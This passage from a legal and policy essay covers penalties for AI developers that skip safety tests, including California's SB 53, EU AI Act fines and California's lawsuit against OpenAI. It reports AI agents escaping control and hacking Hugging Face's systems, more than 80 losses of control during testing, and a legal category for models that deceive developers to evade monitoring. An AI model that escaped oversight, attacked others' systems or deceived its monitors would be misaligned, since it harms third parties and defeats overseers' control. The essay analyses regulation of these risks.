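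The Supreme Court has since made it harder to stop a project on these grounds. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it required people seeking an early injunction to show that irreparable injury was likely, not merely possible. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it came close to a harmless-error rule, saying that a defective study need not undo a project's approval unless there is reason to think a better one might have led the agency to refuse.

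A skipped evaluation of a company's most capable model resembles *Marsh* more than a typical harmless error. Appeal judges can read the rest of the trial record and estimate what the jury would have done without the mistake. When a developer skips its main test for a danger, much of the evidence needed for a similar estimate is missing. The risk also falls on people who had no part in the decision, and the company may be reluctant to withdraw a model that customers have started to use.

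In the earlier invented example, skipping the test raised the average loss per release from 7.42 to 20. By Breyer's reasoning, that increase is the injury, even if the release causes no harm. Skipping a test that could not have changed the decision does not raise the average loss, so under *Marsh* not every missed step is a serious wrong.

Harmless error is the better comparison when the developer has other good evidence from before the release, or when it ran the test but published the result late. The developer should then have to prove that the lapse made no difference, as the state had to in *Chapman*, because the developer holds the records and gained from launching sooner. The comparison with *Marsh* also weakens with time, because a court could still halt the work on Sears Island, but most of the added risk from an untested model is over once the developer has withdrawn it.

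### What California's SB 53 requires

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own framework mostly risked embarrassment. California changed that with SB 53, which took effect in January. The law (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies most strictly to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

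Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. For each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, no later than the day it deploys the model. Under this rule, Google could not have published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card weeks after releasing the model.

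A company that fails to comply with its framework, or to publish a required document, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The amount depends on the violation's severity, which the law does not define. The penalty does not require harm, so a court could fine a company for a harmless breach, though it could presumably treat the lack of harm as a sign of low severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

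The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that skipped a step and then claimed a perfect record could commit a second violation. Staff who work on these risks are protected from retaliation if they report a suspected breach of the law to the Attorney General, whether or not the breach caused harm.

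Harm matters much more to what a company has to report. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

| Incident | Harm needed before the company must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Some resulting harm |
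| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If thieves copy a model's weights but nobody has been hurt yet, the developer doesn't have to report the theft as the first kind of incident, even though the thieves might use the model to hurt people later.

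These limits were deliberate. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits. The committee presents all these changes as responses to the bill's opponents.

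After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

A high threshold spares officials from sorting through hundreds of trivial reports. But it fits badly with the law's purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. Harmless incidents let policymakers gather that evidence without anyone being hurt. SB 53 also doesn't make a harmless breach of a company's framework in itself reportable to the state, so the Attorney General may never hear of a breach he could punish.

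### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain that OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four dangers and assign a risk tier from one to three for each: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

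OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards mentioned the tiers. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that the law lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its work on the most serious risks, and the new document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It had published evaluations of the models under the older framework and had given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyberattacks.

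For cyberattacks, OpenAI could make a fairly good case that the missing tiers made no difference, because a tier might have added little to the "critical" rating. The case is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not cover. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, in which case outsiders lack information that its managers had. If it never assigned them, it skipped a step it had set for itself only a few weeks before the first release.

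If the Attorney General pursued the allegation and won, the maximum penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. It would be $3 million if the court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted one per missing tier, since the allegation covers four dangers for each of three releases. Neither figure would depend on whether the models had hurt anyone, because the allegation concerns missing assessments.

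### Fines under the EU AI Act

Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, whereas SB 53 sets no such condition for penalising a company that fails to follow its framework.

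When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and keep the fine proportionate and appropriate. It must also consider any commitments the company has made, including those in codes of practice. A three-day delay is clearly less serious in duration than an eleven-month gap.

Article 101 does not list actual damage among these criteria. Article 99, which covers fines for other breaches of the Act, does list the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. A provider could still argue that a harmless breach was less grave, but the Commission could answer that the breach was grave because of the danger the provider had failed to check for.

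### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but does not mention SB 53.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". CBS News' *California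 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that he cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. If he can prove this, he will have shown that OpenAI was at fault given what it knew before the attack, without relying on how much harm the attack caused.

Under California law, a public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The argument resembles Breyer's reasoning in *Marsh* because the state objects to the risk OpenAI created as well as the damage it did. Bonta also cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI says it lost control of agents during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

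The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be only $400,000. The court might count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes to its practices, and these demands could cost the company far more. A judge could order the changes without estimating the harm in dollars.

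In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with the Attorney General's office. These measures are relevant to what a court should order now, but they don't show that OpenAI tested its models carefully in July.

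The point about other labs partly answers the suggestion that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the company's testing was unsafe. American courts have long held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not having working radios, which could have warned of a storm, even though most tugs did not carry radios.

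No court has tested Bonta's allegations. In late November the case was still at its first stage, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentioned only the filing. The case also involves an intrusion into another company's systems, so even a state victory would not establish how a court would treat a missed test that led to no incident.

### What harmlessness can reasonably reduce

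If a missed test hurt nobody, the company owes nobody compensation. It can also fairly ask for a smaller penalty, because the state has no injury to respond to and the safe outcome is weak evidence that the risk was low. But regulators who forgave every harmless breach would have trouble deterring future breaches.

Suppose a company saves $2 million by skipping a test, and a skipped test leads to visible harm one time in 50. If regulators fine the company only after harm, the fine has to exceed $100 million to make skipping unprofitable on average. If they detect and fine every skipped test, the fine only has to exceed $2 million, and if they detect half, it has to exceed $4 million. California's limit of $1 million per violation would be too low in all three cases, unless the court counted several violations. Regulators can impose a smaller fine after a harmless breach, as long as it still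 outweighs what the company expected to gain.

American aviation regulators waive penalties for some pilots who report their own mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. If the episode was not a crime or an accident, and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years, the Federal Aviation Administration will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, though it can still record the violation.

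AI regulators could likewise impose little or no fine for a harmless, accidental lapse that a company promptly reports. The company would still have to record the breach publicly, because if harmless cases go unlisted, nobody can tell whether it misses one test in 50 or one in five. It would also have to explain the cause, since a calendar error and a decision to protect a launch date can produce the same delay. And it would have to correct whatever went wrong. Anthropic found no clear misuse of its unfiltered models by contractors, but the setting that turned off the filters would have kept exposing those models until somebody changed it.
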